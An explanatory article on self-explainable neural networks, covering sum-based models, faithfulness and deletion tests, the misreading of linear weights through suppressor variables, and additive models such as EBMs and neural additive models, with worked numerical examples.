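# Self-explainable neural networks: sum-pooling, attention and the accuracy they trade for transparency

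## What makes a neural network explain itself

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which are set during training by fitting the function to examples. It takes a list of numbers, such as a patient's blood values or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers to produce one or more numbers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces a score for each class, called a logit. A logit can be any real number, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats such a score as the amount of evidence for or against the class. A final step, usually the softmax function,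 converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Researchers often explain the logit rather than the probability, because the probability of one class also changes when the logit of another class does.

Anyone who has the weights could redo this computation by hand. But after a layer or two, every intermediate number mixes many inputs, and the nonlinear steps make it impossible to separate them by simple bookkeeping. As a result, the network's own arithmetic usually contains no figure for how much of the logit came from a particular pixel.

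A post-hoc explanation gets the figure by running a separate method on the finished network. Occlusion, one of the simplest such methods, covers one patch of the image with grey, runs the network again, and credits the patch with the drop in score. Of the seven approaches to explaining language models that Calderon and Reichart (2024) catalogue in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, five are post-hoc. Post-hoc methods have the large practical advantage of working on existing networks, but they tend to disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (a value of 1 would mean identical rankings of the features). They trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including how a method defines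 the absence of a feature. For example, occluding the same patch with grey, blur or the average colour can give three different explanations.

The alternative is to build a self-explainable model, a network restricted before training so that computing the prediction also produces the explanation. Samek and colleagues include neural networks with "an explicit top-level sum-pooling structure", which add separate terms as the last step in computing the score, provided that each term depends on only one or a few input variables. Assigning credit is then straightforward, because each term's value can go only to those few inputs.

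The terminology is inconsistent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as names for the same idea, and also covers networks that explain a prediction through concepts, prototypes or logical rules instead of a sum over inputs. An obvious drawback of all self-explainable models is that they can explain only themselves. Samek and colleagues point out that using one to explain an existing black box would require it to imitate the black box on every possible input while keeping its restricted structure. Whether people should therefore prefer transparent models from the start is a separate question that depends largely on accuracy.

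### The general form and its three choices

Most sum-based designs fit one formula:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x_{G_i})$$

Here $x$ is the whole input and $f(x)$ is the logit or the predicted value. $G_i$ is a feature group, a subset of the input features, and $x_{G_i}$ is the input restricted to that subset. The function $h_i$ turns the restricted input into a number, which the coefficient $\theta_i(x)$ multiplies to give the contribution of group $i$. The constant $b$ is the score before any contribution is added. You, Qu and colleagues (2023) use this formula without $b$ to define a "self-attributing neural network" in *Sum-of-Parts*.

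A designer has three things to choose.

The groups $G_i$ determine the units of the explanation. You et al. classify earlier models by their groups: neural additive models use one feature per group, the image classifier BagNet uses large patches, and the text classifier FRESH selects a single subset of the words. Small groups give precise explanations, but larger ones can capture features that matter only in combination.

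The functions $h_i$ can be as simple as the feature value itself or as complex as a deep network. Anyone can plot a function of one variable, which is an advantage over a function of a thousand pixels.

The coefficients $\theta_i$ can be constants, as in an ordinary linear model, or a second network can compute them for every input. As the notation $\theta_i(x)$ indicates, each coefficient can depend on the whole input, while $h_i$ takes only its own group.

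Every version has a small ambiguity. If we add 5 to one $h_i$ whose coefficient is 1 and subtract 5 from $b$, the predictions don't change, but that contribution grows by 5. A contribution is therefore meaningful only relative to a reference, such as the average contribution over the training data. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about post-hoc methods, which all need a reference even if their users don't state one.

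### Why a sum alone does not suffice

For two features with values $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the function $3x_1 + x_2^2$ equals $6 + 9 = 15$. The first feature contributes 6 and the second 9. If $x_2$ drops to zero, the first feature still contributes 6, because its term doesn't depend on $x_2$.

Now consider $(x_1 + x_2)^2$, which equals 25 at the same point. It too is a sum of two terms, one for each feature, or at least it looks like one:

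$$(x_1 + x_2)^2 = x_1(x_1 + x_2) + x_2(x_1 + x_2) = 10 + 15$$

But multiplying out the brackets shows that both terms contain the product $x_1x_2$. If $x_2$ is set to zero, the term that supposedly belongs to $x_1$ falls from 10 to 4, although $x_1$ is still 2. The split is also arbitrary, because we could just as well give the whole cross term $2x_1x_2$ to the first feature and report 16 and 9.

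The function $(x_1+x_2)^2$ cannot be written as a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. For any such sum, $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$ is zero because all the terms cancel, but for $(x_1+x_2)^2$ it is $4 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 2$. The nonzero result comes from an interaction, an effect of the two features together that no sum of separate effects can reproduce.

The bad split fits the general form. If $h_1 = x_1$ and $\theta_1(x) = x_1 + x_2$, and likewise for the second feature, each group contains one feature, as the cleanest designs require, but the interaction has moved into the coefficients. Any function $F(x)$ can pass as a single "contribution of $x_1$" wherever $x_1$ is not zero, with $F(x)/x_1$ as the coefficient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) acknowledge this problem with their own starting point in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. With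 unconstrained coefficients, they write, the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network. Ji and colleagues similarly warn that terms that depend on higher-order interactions lead to unstable interpretations.

Samek and colleagues' condition is stricter than the formula because it applies to the whole term, including the coefficient. A model with constant coefficients and small groups meets it, but a model whose coefficients depend on the full input does not. That model needs some other restraint, such as a training penalty that keeps the coefficients nearly constant between neighbouring inputs. For $(x_1+x_2)^2$, one can also put both features into one group and report a contribution of 25 for the pair. This is correct but, as with any larger group, doesn't show how much each feature contributed.

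### Whole models and readable parts

If the terms meet the condition, what a person can do with them depends on two properties that Lipton (2016) distinguished in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, simulatability and decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once and, given the input and the parameters, work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation.

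The function $3x_1 + x_2^2$ is both simulatable and decomposable. A sum of two hundred plotted curves is only decomposable, because a person can read each curve but can't hold them all in mind. Lipton used this distinction to argue against the habit of calling linear models interpretable and deep networks opaque. A linear model with enough features is no longer simulatable, and one built on heavily engineered features is no longer decomposable, because no one can say what the individual inputs mean. He thought a compact neural network could well be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree.

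Self-explainable networks are mostly designed to be decomposable, meaning that a reader should be able to analyse their components independently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of interpretable models, includes shape functions, the learned curves of additive models, among these components. With images, the decomposition stops earlier, at the level of the patch. If $h_i$ is a deep network applied to one patch, the reader can see that the patch added 4.2 to the logit for "goldfish", but not how the network computed that number. This can still be useful because it rules out the rest of the image as a source of the 4.2.

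### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model's computation used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it must be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. To show the danger of confusing the two, they describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They also reject user performance as evidence of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights would be entirely false as an account of the model.

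The sum in a self-attributing network is faithful by construction, according to You and colleagues. Jacovi and Goldberg say that inherent interpretability is a claim until someone proves it, and that such models must pass the same tests as post-hoc methods. Both positions are defensible because they concern different statements. It is true by construction that a term added 10 to the score, but saying that feature $x_1$ is responsible for those 10 points is a further claim, and a bad one in the case of $(x_1+x_2)^2$. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that complex models can be perfectly faithful, and prefer to measure faithfulness by degree.

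The usual measurement is the deletion test. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) rank an image's pixels by the importance the explanation assigns them, remove them starting with the most important, and plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, counts in favour of the explanation. The companion insertion test adds pixels to a blurred image in the same order, and here a steep rise counts in the explanation's favour.

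Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, and the replacement can itself affect the classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues note that pasting an oval region onto a plain canvas may lead a classifier to report a balloon. A fast drop in the score can also mislead, because a method can find the pixels to which the network is most sensitive without finding the object. Samek and colleagues tested integrated gradients, a post-hoc method that accumulates the score's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image. After 10% of the pixels were removed, a picture of a dog had lost most of its score but still looked almost intact.

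In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 explanation methods and over 2,000 images, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the value used to replace deleted features. They proved that this also happens for a linear model. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes a linear score by weight times value, so explanations that multiply the two rank highest. Adding random noise to the feature changes the score by weight times noise, regardless of the feature's value, so explanations based on the weights alone rank highest. Since the ranking depends on the replacement even for a linear model, the test's results on deep networks deserve some suspicion.

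Researchers have tried to improve the feature-removal test. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper, proposes retraining the network after removing features, so that a drop in accuracy reflects lost information more than strange-looking inputs. But if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. Retraining also produces a different network from the one that needed explaining. The test without retraining remains common. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, published in 2026, scores methods by insertion area minus deletion area, and uses two kinds of perturbation because the scores are known to be sensitive to that choice.

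For models built as sums, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remove a feature by setting its coefficient to zero, which needs no grey pixels. They consider this more reliable, and it does avoid odd inputs. But on the logit scale the test can't fail, since deleting a term always lowers the sum by that term. Deleting the feature from the input is more revealing. With $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, setting the features to zero one at a time lowers $3x_1 + x_2^2$ by 6 and 9, exactly their contributions. It lowers $(x_1+x_2)^2$ by 16 and 21, although the reported contributions are 10 and 15. The standard deletion curve would miss this discrepancy because it uses only the order of the features, which is correct.

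### Stability

Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure it by finding, among all inputs within a small distance of the original, the one whose explanation changes most relative to the change in the input (or in the $h_i$, where these are learned concepts). A larger ratio means a less stable explanation. When they added faint noise to a handwritten digit, the network's predicted probability moved by at most 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed considerably.

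Such a result gives good reason to distrust an explanation, though the inference assumes that a model which gives similar answers to similar inputs reached them in a similar way. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption explicitly, and it can be false. A good stability score doesn't establish much on its own either, since an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable and worthless. The split of $(x_1+x_2)^2$ is also stable. Both its coefficients equal $x_1+x_2$, and taken together they never change by more than twice the distance the input moves, yet 12 of the 25 points still belong to neither feature alone.

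## Linear models and the reading of their weights

A linear model is the simplest case of the general form. Each feature group holds one feature, $h_i$ is that feature's own value, and the coefficient is a constant $w_i$, called a weight:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

In linear regression, $f(x)$ is the predicted quantity itself, such as a price. In logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes, $f(x)$ is a logit, and an S-shaped function turns it into a probability:

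$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}$$

Each term in a linear model depends on only one feature, so we can see exactly how the model arrived at its score, but it is much less clear what we can infer about the world from the weights.

### Weights and contributions

Take an invented model that estimates the risk of a disease from blood pressure (in millimetres of mercury), age (in years) and smoking (1 for smokers, 0 for everyone else):

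$$f = -9 + 0.08 \cdot \text{pressure} - 0.04 \cdot \text{age} + 0.8 \cdot \text{smoker}$$

A 60-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 150 gets a score of $-9 + 12 - 2.4 + 0.8 = 1.4$, which corresponds to a probability of 80%.

Comparing the weights or the contributions of two inputs reveals little about their relative importance. The weight of smoking is ten times the weight of blood pressure, but weights depend on the units. With pressure in kilopascals, its weight would be about 0.6 instead of 0.08, and every prediction would stay the same. Blood pressure contributes fifteen times as much to the score as smoking, and the contribution $w_i x_i$ does not depend on the units. However, the 12 points from blood pressure compare the patient with somebody whose blood pressure is zero, which no living patient has.

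It makes more sense to measure each feature from a reference value $\tilde{x}_i$:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i w_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

Samek and colleagues use the same product of slope and difference to approximate nonlinear models near a reference point. A feature gets a large contribution only if its value differs from the reference and the output is sensitive to it. For the patient above, three references give three explanations:

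| Reference | Score at reference | Pressure | Age | Smoking | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features zero | −9.0 | +12.0 | −2.4 | +0.8 | 1.4 |
| Average patient (pressure 125, age 50, a quarter smoke) | −0.8 | +2.0 | −0.4 | +0.6 | 1.4 |
| Non-smoker of 60 with pressure 120 | −1.8 | +2.4 | 0 | +0.8 | 1.4 |

All three rows are correct. The second explains why the patient scores higher than the average patient. The third explains why he scores higher than a healthy person of his own age, so age contributes nothing to the difference. Standardising the features before training, by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, amounts to choosing the second row, even if unintentionally.

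### Why the terms add as logits but not as probabilities

With two classes, the logit is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$. Adding 0.6 for smoking therefore multiplies the odds by $e^{0.6}$, about 1.8, whatever the patient's initial risk. The change in probability depends on that risk, and is 14 percentage points for the average patient, whose risk is 31%, but less than one point for a patient at 98%.

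Changes in probability calculated separately for each feature don't add up to the total change either. Starting from the average patient, blood pressure alone raises the risk by 46 points, age alone lowers it by 8, and smoking alone raises it by 14. These sum to 52 points, but the risk actually rises by 49, from 31% to 80%. Adding the features one after another does account for all 49 points, but then each feature's share depends on the order. Smoking gets 14 points if it comes first and 11 if it comes last. On the logit scale, the contributions add up exactly and don't depend on the order, but few people think in logits.

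*Visual Explanation of Evidence with Additive Classifiers* (Poulin and colleagues, 2006) describes ExplainD, an early system that used this arithmetic to show users the evidence for and against a classification graphically. It worked with logistic regression, linear support vector machines and naive Bayes. The first two already compute a weighted sum. Naive Bayes multiplies one probability factor per feature, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Users could also trace a piece of evidence back to its source, where possible, and try out changes to the data, which works well with a sum because changing one feature changes only one term.

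Poulin and colleagues wanted explanations because end-users in some fields won't accept a classifier without them. But a user who sees that age contributed −0.4 may well conclude that older people are at lower risk, a conclusion the model doesn't support.

### A large weight on pure noise

Linear coefficients do not in general "represent association strength between a feature and the outcome", although this is the natural reading and the one given in *Inherently interpretable models*, a set of university lecture slides by Chen, Covert and Lee (2022).

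Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a counterexample with two channels of a brain recording. The first picks up the signal of interest $s$ plus a strong disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the heartbeat:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The best model subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. If the signal is 1 and the heartbeat adds 5 to both channels, the channels are 6 and 5, and their contributions are +6 and −5. The weights suggest that both channels matter equally, yet the second contains none of the signal.

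A noise channel can even get the larger weight. In a second example, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other only 0.04, but the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The combination has a correlation of 0.92. More data would not correct these weights, because they are the right ones for prediction.

The weight of −1 describes how the model computes its output. If $x_2$ rises by 1 and $x_1$ stays the same, the output falls by 1. This number is needed to work out how a broken second sensor would affect the predictions. It does not show whether $x_2$ is associated with the target, or what a stronger heartbeat would do, since that would raise both channels and leave the output unchanged. According to Haufe and colleagues, two nonzero weights show only that the signal is present in at least one of the channels.

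A suppressor is a variable, like $x_2$, that carries no information about the target by itself but helps remove irrelevant variation from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model has to adjust the reading for age. The −0.04 in the invented model could come from such an adjustment, since a pressure of 150 is less unusual at 60 than at 30. A chart of contributions would not distinguish this from a real protective effect of age.

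Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, construct a case simple enough to solve by hand. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and has nothing to do with what they ate that morning. Bayes' rule then yields a logistic model as the best possible classifier:

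$$\text{logit} = 0.4 \cdot \text{glucose} - 0.16 \cdot \text{carbohydrates} - 43.7$$

For a glucose reading of 120, the model gives a 99% probability of diabetes if the patient skipped breakfast and 0.5% if the carbohydrate intake was 60. The diagnosis here depends on breakfast, although breakfast alone leaves the probability at 15%.

The deletion test can also credit a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that a version of the test does so when the features are correlated, as does permutation importance, which scrambles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model gets. Crediting the suppressor is correct if the question is what the model uses.

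*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the widespread belief that linear models are easy to interpret. That goes a little too far, because anyone can still recompute $x_1 - x_2$ and see exactly how the model reached its answer. The examples show that this calculation does not by itself justify a claim about the data, which is the inference most readers want to make.

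### Converting weights into activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues call a model that computes the target from the data a backward model, and one that describes how the data arise from the target a forward model. Weights in a backward model have two jobs, amplifying the signal and cancelling noise, and a single number per feature can't show how much of each it is doing. Their remedy is to convert the weights into an activation pattern, the coefficients of the matching forward model. For a model with one output $\hat{s}$, the entry for feature $j$ is

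$$a_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j, \hat{s})}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

This is the slope of an ordinary regression of the feature on the model's output. For several outputs, the formula becomes $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$, where $W$ holds the weights, and $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ are the covariance matrices of the features and the outputs.

In the two-channel example, the output equals $s$. If the signal $s$ and the heartbeat $d$ are independent, $\operatorname{Cov}(s+d, s) = \operatorname{Var}(s)$ and $\operatorname{Cov}(d, s) = 0$. The weights $(1, -1)$ therefore become the pattern $(1, 0)$, which correctly places the signal in the first channel only.

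Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels each, in which the disturbance was six times as strong as the signal. The raw weights of logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true signal pattern, while the activation patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The spurious weights in a corner of the grid with no signal were so consistent across the simulations that they would have passed a significance test.

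The conversion assumes that the forward model is linear and that the part of the data the forward model leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the model's output. If there are several outputs, none may be a linear combination of the others. Most importantly, the model must have extracted the signal well. If it had learned $x_1 - 0.8x_2$, which equals $s + 0.2d$, and the signal and heartbeat had equal variance, the pattern would give the heartbeat channel 0.19 instead of zero. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking the model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. The pattern also highlights any feature correlated with the output, whatever the reason, so it doesn't establish causes.

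For ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the target, which anyone could compute without the model. The pattern describes the data and would be a poor guide to what the model does when a sensor breaks. The weights describe how the model's output depends on its inputs, so a reader may need both.

Brain researchers have adopted the method cautiously. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* reports only the size of the pattern entries, because their sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as the class labels. Haufe and colleagues had treated the sign as meaningful.

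Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, show that suppressors also get credit in additive models, where curves replace the weights, and they extend activation patterns to these models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the same problem in linear approximations of nonlinear models. Both remedies in effect relate each feature to the target separately.

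Martin and Haufe object that this misses interactions. If the target is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, neither flip alone helps predict it. They start from Shapley values, which measure how much the expected target changes when a feature becomes known, averaged over all the sets of other features that might already be known. Ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look like protection against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's variant treats the other features as set from outside rather than observed, and attributes no protective effect to breakfast. The method requires knowledge of which variables cause which, and data alone generally can't provide it.

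### Correlated features and unstable weights

Suppressors get stable weights that are easy to misread, but the weights of other correlated features are hard to determine. If two columns of a data set are identical, the models $3x_1$, $3x_2$ and $103x_1 - 100x_2$ make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the columns are nearly identical, the weights depend on the small differences between them, which may be mostly noise, so a new sample can produce very different weights.

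The usual warning sign is a high variance inflation factor, which measures how much correlation between features inflates the sampling variance of a weight. For two features with correlation $r$, it equals $1/(1-r^2)$, which is about 5 at $r = 0.9$ and about 50 at $r = 0.99$.

This diagnostic says nothing about suppression, as *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) points out. For two standardised features, the one with the weaker correlation to the outcome gets the weight

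$$w_{\text{weak}} = \frac{r_{y,\text{weak}} - r_{y,\text{strong}}\, r_{1,2}}{1 - r_{1,2}^2}$$

where $r_{1,2}$ is the correlation between the features. Suppose the features correlate at 0.3 with each other and at 0.1 and 0.5 with the outcome. The weaker feature gets $(0.1 - 0.15)/0.91 = -0.05$, a negative weight for a positive association, while the inflation factor is a harmless 1.10. To find out whether this had happened in their own data, the researchers refitted each feature alone. Of three suspicious results, they attributed only one to suppression.

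Penalising large weights during training helps somewhat. Given two identical columns, a ridge penalty on the squared weights splits the weight of 3 into 1.5 and 1.5. A lasso penalty on the absolute values, which tends to set weights to exactly zero, is the same whether the weight is split that way or given entirely to one column. In the simulations of Haufe and colleagues, lasso raised the match between the weights and the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.65, and ridge raised it to 0.76, still well short of the activation patterns. A short list of nonzero weights therefore doesn't prove that only those features carry the signal.

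### Hundreds of features

With hundreds of features, even a linear model is no longer simulatable in Lipton's sense. The usual response is to show only the largest contributions, which can mislead badly. Suppose ten features contribute +0.3 each and another 290 contribute −0.02 each. A chart of the top ten shows a total of +3 for the class, but the other features add up to −5.8. With $b = 0$, the score is −2.8, so the model predicts against the class. Reporting the sum of the omitted contributions would reveal the problem, though not which features caused it.

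Longer lists also make each weight harder to interpret. In the two-channel example, $x_2$ has a weight of −1 alongside $x_1$ but would have a weight of zero alone. With 300 features, each weight describes how the output changes when one feature changes and the other 299 stay fixed. If the features are strongly correlated, that may never happen in practice.

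## Additive models with one function per feature

A linear model describes the effect of age with a single number, so every extra year changes the score by the same amount. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_K(x_K)$$

The curve $f_i$, called the shape function of feature $i$, turns the feature's value into its contribution to the sum. It can bend, jump or stay flat. The link function $g$ sets the scale of the sum. It has no effect when the model predicts a price, and it turns the probability into a logit when there are two classes. If every $f_i$ is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

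Each term depends on only one feature, so a GAM meets the strict condition of Samek and colleagues. To explain a prediction, we read the height of each curve at the patient's value for that feature and add the heights. The curves are the same for every patient, so $K$ plots describe the whole model. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) stress in *Neural Additive Models* that these plots show exactly how the model computes its predictions.

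Statisticians first fitted the curves with splines, which are polynomials joined smoothly end to end. Splines tend to smooth away sudden jumps, but medical data contain real ones, for instance at the blood pressure where doctors start treatment. Boosted trees and neural networks can learn such jumps.

### Curves from boosted trees

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from many small decision trees. Each tree uses one feature, divides that feature's range into a few intervals and assigns a constant to each, so its output is a step function. Training begins with flat curves. Using only the first feature, the algorithm fits a small tree to the part of the outcome that the model doesn't yet explain. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve, then moves on to the next feature. After the last feature, it returns to the first. All the trees for a feature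 add up to a single curve, however many there are.

Taking the features in turn matters when they overlap. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) states that fixed turns and small steps together keep the order of the features from influencing the result. An algorithm that always picked the most useful feature next would give most of a shared effect to the strongest feature.

Lou and colleagues (2013) added terms $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for selected pairs of features. A reader can inspect each term as a heat map. The algorithm fits the single-feature curves first, so that they account for as much of the effect as possible. It then ranks the pairs by how well they fit what the curves leave unexplained. Since 46 features give 1,035 possible pairs, it keeps only a few, at most ten according to Agarwal and colleagues.

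### One small network per feature

A neural additive model (NAM) gives each feature a separate small network with one input and one output. The model adds the networks' outputs to a constant, and gradient descent trains all the networks together to reduce the error of the sum. Agarwal and colleagues used two designs, one with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 ordinary units, and one with a single hidden layer of 1,024 "exp-centered" units (ExU).

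"Neural Additive Models" introduced the ExU because ordinary networks fit sudden jumps poorly. Its test used 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, each with a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and 100 labels drawn from that probability. A perfect fit has to jump at almost every point. An ordinary network with 1,024 units still produced a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data, although it had more than enough capacity to fit the jumps. Training on small batches caused the problem, since it disappeared when every step used all the data.

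An ExU computes

$$h(x) = f\left(e^{w}(x - b)\right)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned. In an ordinary unit, the slope is the weight itself, so a steep jump requires a very large weight. Here the slope is $e^w$, and raising $w$ from 3 to 4 increases it from 20 to 55. The function $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero and caps the output, in these models at 1. With $w = 3.5$, the output climbs from 0 to 1 while $x$ moves by only 0.03, then stays flat. The unit can therefore put a jump in one place without tilting the rest of the curve.

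A network that can fit any jump will also fit noise, so Agarwal and colleagues regularised heavily. They penalised large weights and contributions, and during training they randomly switched off individual units (dropout) and whole feature networks (feature dropout). They also averaged the predictions of 20 models trained on different splits of the data. The ExU raised the score on a fraud data set from about 0.974 to 0.980, but it made little difference to accuracy on intensive-care data, and the best models for house prices and credit scores used ordinary units.

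The table gives their results for predicting deaths in intensive care (the MIMIC-II data set), card fraud, Californian house prices and FICO credit scores. A higher area under the curve (AUC) or a lower root-mean-square error (RMSE) is better.

| Model | Intensive care (AUC) | Fraud (AUC) | House prices (RMSE) | Credit scores (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
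| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Boosted trees with interactions | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Full neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The paper describes its AUC as the area under the precision–recall curve. Only 0.17% of the transactions are fraudulent, so scores near 0.98 would be remarkable on that measure. I suspect the scores are instead areas under the ROC curve, which is the more common measure.

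Curves clearly beat straight lines on every dataset except fraud, where the differences are about as large as the variation between test folds. NAMs and EBMs are practically tied. The full network is clearly better on house prices, which depend on latitude and longitude jointly, and the NAM's error there is 14% higher.

Since the two are equally accurate, the reason to choose networks over trees is mainly their flexibility. For example, Agarwal and colleagues trained one NAM with separate outputs for men and women on the COMPAS data, which cover reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida. The AUC rose only from 0.737 to 0.739, but the curves for race differed between the sexes, which a single shared curve would have hidden.

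### The asthma curve

The best-known shape function comes from a model of pneumonia deaths by Caruana and colleagues (2015). The model had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Di Cecco describes this as a triage artefact that a dense network would have exploited without anyone noticing. In an additive model, asthma has its own term, so anyone who plots it can see that its value is lower for patients with asthma than for everyone else.

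If doctors treat pneumonia patients with asthma sooner and more intensively, fewer of them die, and the records contain only the outcome after treatment. The model then correctly predicts the recorded deaths, but it would be dangerous to use it in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, to decide who can safely go home.

Users can repair an additive model directly by editing one term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have asthma and that the asthma term is −0.36 for them and +0.04 for the rest. Setting the term to zero multiplies an asthma patient's odds of death by $e^{0.36}$, about 1.4, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes 14%. Everyone else's logit falls by 0.04, and no other curve changes. A doctor who thinks that untreated asthma raises the risk could redraw the term above zero, though the data don't show how far. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents an interactive tool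 for such edits.

The edited model will probably score worse on the hospital's records, because asthma patients in those records did die less often. Agarwal and colleagues expect the same drop in accuracy if someone zeroes the race curve in the reoffending model. Lower test accuracy therefore doesn't count against the edit.

They advise keeping a suspect feature during training and removing its curve afterwards. If we drop asthma from the data before training, a correlated feature, such as a prescription for an inhaler, can take over its effect, and the artefact becomes harder to find. But zeroing the curve removes only what the model learned in that curve, and other curves may already contain some of the effect.

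A surprising curve can also be right. The NAM for intensive care predicted a lower risk of death for patients with AIDS, and doctors told Agarwal and colleagues that this was probably correct. AIDS is relatively treatable, and patients admitted to intensive care because of it usually weren't admitted for something worse. The asthma and AIDS terms look alike on a plot, so a reader needs medical knowledge to judge which is right.

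Some oddities come from how the data were handled. In the same model, risk drops sharply where a measure of oxygen uptake equals 332, the average filled in for patients without a measurement, most of whom were healthier. Risk also dips just above systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. *NODE-GAM* (2021), which builds additive models from trainable trees, warns that such patterns are associations and that causal claims require separate studies.

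### One prediction, several sets of curves

Different sets of curves can describe the same model, because a constant added to one curve can be subtracted from another. The usual remedy is to subtract from each curve its average over the training data and add these averages to the constant $b$. A positive contribution is then above average for that feature, and setting a curve to zero leaves the average score unchanged.

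Pairwise terms cause a bigger problem, because they can absorb the effects of single features. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show this with two yes-or-no features. Take a score that is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. All three models below compute it:

| Model | Constant | Each feature alone (absent / present) | Pair term: neither / exactly one / both |
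|---|---|---|---|
| Pair only | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Strong single effects | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 / −1 |
| Purified | 0.25 | −0.25 / +0.25 | +0.25 / −0.25 / +0.25 |

A reader would conclude from the first model that neither feature has any effect by itself, and from the second that each adds a full point. The two models make identical predictions, so no test on data can distinguish them.

Lengerich and colleagues resolve this with the functional ANOVA, a decomposition that lets a pair term contain only what single-feature curves cannot express. In practice, every row and every column of the pair table must average zero. Their algorithm, which they call purification, gets there by moving averages around:

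1. Take the average of each row of the pair table, subtract it from that row and add it to the curve of the row's feature.
2. Do the same with the columns and the other feature, and repeat both steps until all the averages are zero.
3. Move the average of each curve into the constant.

In the "pair only" model, the rows average 0 and 0.5. Moving these averages into the first feature's curve leaves a table with 0 and 0 in one row and −0.5 and 0.5 in the other. The columns now average −0.25 and 0.25. Moving these into the second feature's curve, and then the first curve's average of 0.25 into the constant, gives the purified model. One pass is enough here because all four combinations have equal weight. Unequal weights require more passes, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

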